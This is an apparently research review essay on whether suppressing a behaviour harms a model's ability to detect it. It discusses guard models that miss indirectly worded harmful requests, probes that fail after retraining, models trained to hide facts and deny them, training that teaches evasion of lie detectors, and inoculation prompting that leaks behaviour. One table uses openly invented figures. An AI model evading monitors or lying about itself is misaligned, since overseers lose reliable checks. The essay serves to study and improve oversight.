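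A reviewer can also reach the right conclusion and report the wrong one. During the work for *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a safety-tuned judge model sometimes described a text as harmful in its reasoning and then gave the opposite verdict. The researchers now ask the judge for a yes or no on each criterion and combine the answers in code. The judge evidently had the information it needed, so the fault was in how it reported its verdict, and changing the question was enough to avoid it.

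Models sometimes fail to flag harmful material because nobody has asked them to look for it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on innocent tasks that contained harmful material. Every model gave far fewer harmful responses when prompted to run a safety check, and the models' actions matched their own safety verdicts more than 93% of the time. They could tell harmful material from harmless, but often didn't do so unprompted. A model reviewing code for bugs might likewise pass over a deceptive comment that it would recognize if asked.

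Refusals interfere most directly with writing test cases. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker and Jongen, 2026) rebuilt a collection of model-written hate speech for testing detectors and found that newer models had safeguards against writing it. This finding isn't evidence that the models have lost the ability to recognize hate speech, but the safeguards are an obstacle for anyone who needs the test cases, whether or not the models can still recognize it.

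### Testing a model as a reviewer

Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would train a behavior out of a model and compare how well the model detects that behavior in other models' answers before and after the training. The claim that this training makes models worse reviewers therefore relies on indirect evidence, and some of the indirect evidence is against it.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, which compares how well heavily safety-trained and "uncensored" models detect hate speech. The safety-trained models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. Assigning a political persona also swayed the safety-trained models less. If suppression generally destroyed recognition, we would expect the safety-trained models to do worse. But the study compared different models rather than one model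 before and after training, and Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution against crediting safety alignment alone. Accuracy also depends both on how well a model can distinguish hate speech from other speech and on how readily it applies the label.

Azmat and colleagues found that tuned models ranked harmful replies better than their base versions did, but the models had also learned to follow instructions during tuning. Both results concern harm, and there is no comparable result for flattery.

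### Whether large models know too much for the loss to matter

A skeptic could argue that a large model has read so many insults, scams and fawning letters that no realistic amount of training will stop it from recognizing them. Rathi and Radford's results lend this some support, since their larger filtered models were better than their smaller ones at telling medical from nonmedical words.

Training away a behavior probably does little harm to a model's ability to catch blatant examples of it, but even a small loss of sensitivity would make the model miss many more subtle ones. Suppose a model reviewing texts may flag only 1% of harmless ones, and the training lowers its sensitivity, d′, by 0.5. If d′ was 5 for blatant cases, the share it catches falls from 99.6% to 98.5%. If d′ was 2.3 for subtle cases, the share falls from 49% to 30%. These d′ values are invented, but the arithmetic holds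 for any reviewer that fits the standard signal detection model.

Existing reviewers have much more trouble with subtle cases. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wordings with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne also tested four guards (models that screen text for danger), each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% and 15%. AUC, which measures how well a guard separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones across all thresholds, also fell, from between 0.96 and 1.00 on blunt requests to between 0.70 and 0.96 on indirect ones, so a stricter threshold can't explain the drop.

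The guards were partly reacting to blunt wording itself. Karne computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for indirect and blunt wordings, and added it to the guard's activations while it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The guard's flag rate rose from 26% to 100%, although the text hadn't changed. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues found a similar shortcut in hate-speech detection, where models did worse on hateful text without profanity and on harmless text with it.

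These findings show where a loss would do damage, but not that suppression caused the weakness. The filtered models that could still identify medicine as a whole struggled with distinctions within it, and a model that has the concept of race can still read "black" as a color. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that removing detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities could stop a model from spotting similar ones elsewhere. The paper offers no experiment to support this, but the argument is plausible for cases that take expertise to judge.

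### Why an old probe can fail

When a model used as a reviewer won't answer or answers badly, a probe on its activations can be used instead. But the probe's weights and threshold stay fixed when the model changes. If the change shifts all the activations uniformly, only the threshold becomes wrong, but if it rotates the direction that separates the two kinds of text, the probe's weights no longer match that direction.

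Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out the cost of rotation in a simple case. If the two kinds of text form round clouds of equal size and their direction turns by an angle θ, then

*d′* of the old probe = cos θ × *d′* of a new probe

If a new probe has a d′ of 2.4 (an AUC of 0.96), the old probe still has an AUC of 0.93 after the concept's direction rotates by 30°. After a rotation of 80°, the old probe's AUC is 0.62, and someone who looked only at that probe might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the concept.

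Ordinary post-training seems to modestly turn the direction a probe relies on. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models, some of them chat models and others fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction had turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. Thresholds transferred much less well between test sets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in the first collection caught 19% to 34% in another. On that second collection, one probe beat a classifier that used only the text by just 0.03, so it added little information beyond the text itself.

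In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers instead trained against the probe itself, fine-tuning models to move their activations to the harmless side of a fixed probe. The activations moved, but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step so that it followed the activations, harmful answers became rarer. New probes on the finished models separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 in the original models.

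The models had therefore retained the information an auditor needs, even though their answers could suggest otherwise. When asked how to make a bomb, one of these models gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish." An auditor could not tell from that answer alone whether the model had understood the request.

Refitting a probe to the new model's activations can also show that the model has lost information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes whose accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps and recovered once researchers realigned them with the model. Under another training objective, which pulled activations toward whatever a probe could reconstruct from them, newly trained probes lost accuracy too, and the researchers concluded that the information was gone.

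Probes for lying face a further difficulty because a false self-report is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something and used their written reasoning to check what they believed. One model assumed that every user was a woman and chose feminine word endings in French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models (0.50 is chance). A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed their lies. According to Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, training against a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade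 the detector, depending on the conditions.

### A before-and-after audit

A developer about to train flattery out of a model could find out what else the training changes. This requires saving a copy of the model beforehand to compare with the trained one. Ideally, the developer would also give a second copy an equal amount of preference training on something unrelated, to show which changes any further training would cause.

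1. **Build matched examples.** Write pairs of replies with the same words of praise, one about good work and one about poor work, and include restrained compliments as well as gushing ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes similar care with sycophancy. In its data, 29% of the examples without sycophancy show an assistant agreeing with a user who is right, so a probe that has learned only to detect agreement gets them wrong.
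2. **Test recognition.** Ask each copy, with the same prompt, whether each reply flatters, and compute d′ and the criterion *c*. Record refusals separately, because counting them as "no" would distort both. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also treats detection as a yes-or-no judgment on single responses, whereas most earlier work measured how often a model is sycophantic.
3. **Grade explanations.** Tell the model which reply in a pair is the flattering one and ask why. People who don't know which copy wrote the explanation then check whether it mentions the gap between praise and merit.
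4. **Check self-reports.** Ask how often the model flatters in a given situation, then have people count how often it does.
5. **Refit the probes.** Run the old probe, fit a new one to each copy, and compare both with a classifier that only counts words.

The table shows an example of the audit with invented numbers for 200 flattering and 200 fair replies. In all three outcomes, the model detects 84% of the flattering replies before training and 50% after.

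| Invented results | Before | After: reluctance | After: changed readout | After: erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False alarms | 16% | 2% | 31% | 31% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *c* | 0 | 1.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Good explanations | 80% | 78% | 40% | 10% |
| Old probe (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| New probe (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Word counts (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

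The reluctant model only applies a stricter criterion, so relaxing its threshold would restore most of the hits it lost. The other two models give identical verdicts, and only the new probe clearly distinguishes them. In the model with a changed readout, the activations still carry the distinction, so worked examples in the prompt or further training may bring it back into the answers. After erasure, the new probe does no better than counting words. Before concluding that the concept was erased, the developer should try other layers and nonlinear probes, and test how quickly the model relearns the concept from a few examples.

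The new probe shows that almost nothing was erased in the second model. The old probe would have been misleading, because its drop to 0.72 looks like partial erasure.

The table omits self-reports because they don't help with this diagnosis. Suppose the model flatters in 6% of its replies after training but reports that it never does. That mismatch is consistent with all three outcomes, though it still matters to anyone who planned to rely on its self-reports.

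Real results would be noisier. Even with 200 replies of each kind, chance alone could move d′ by about half a unit between the two tests. With 50 of each, it could move d′ by about a whole unit. A developer should also repeat the audit after any long stretch of further training, because a representation can keep fading after the behavior disappears, as it did in the hidden-trigger experiment.

### Remedies and their costs

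The simplest remedy is to use a separate reviewer model in which the behavior was never suppressed. This especially suits a filtered model, which has no earlier unsuppressed version to use instead. The reviewer has to follow instructions well, which rules out most base models. The developer also has to pay for a second model and keep it away from the public, because it will still produce the behavior. If the reviewer resembles the uncensored models that Selvaganapathy and Nasim tested, a persona in the prompt may also sway its verdicts.

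A separate reviewer may also share the first model's weaknesses. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The best of Karne's guards let 153 of these through, and the worst let through 321. Karne also found that combining two monitors and counting a flag from either was no better than using the best single monitor at the same false-alarm rate. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a blind spot shared by safety judges and recommends audits that don't rely on those judges. People therefore have to do some of the checking.

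Developers can instead mix recognition examples into the suppression training, so that the model is trained to identify flattery as well as avoid it. Karne's attempts to repair Qwen3Guard suggest that this can work, but that the choice of examples matters. The guard originally caught 24% of the harmful requests that Gemma answered. Fine-tuning it on harmful requests raised this to 42%, and including all three wordings of each request raised it to 98% but caused more false alarms on harmless text. When the training also included harmless requests in matching wordings, the guard caught 89%. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, a common remedy for false alarms, eliminated the improvement on other benchmarks because the guard learned to discount indirect phrasing.

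Qwen3Guard is a dedicated detector, so these figures don't show what would happen in an assistant that is learning to suppress the same behavior. Recognition examples also take a lot of work to write because they need to cover the settings where the model will be used; Laubrock's labeled news texts didn't help with chat messages. Still, adding such examples is probably the first remedy to try for preference training, where the developer already has pairs of good and bad answers and would only need to add a question about what is wrong with the bad one.

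A third approach changes when a behavior appears instead of trying to remove it. Examples include labeling bad text during pretraining and inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model on bad examples along with an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. The model then tends to connect the behavior with the instruction and behaves well when the instruction is absent. Because the model can still produce the behavior, it should also still represent it, though nobody has tested whether such models are better at recognizing it.

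The drawback is that something other than the intended instruction may trigger the behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers fitting Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was included during training, most of the resulting models almost never did so in ordinary use. They did so nearly every time the instruction was present, and often enough to matter when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

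Having the model write its own training examples reduced this kind of leakage in GPT-4.1 but did not eliminate it. After fine-tuning on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under the original instruction 11.6% of the time if it had written the examples itself and 21.6% if another model had. A developer who chooses this approach therefore has to measure how often the behavior occurs under prompts that resemble the training material, including prompts that forbid it, because it may not appear under any others.
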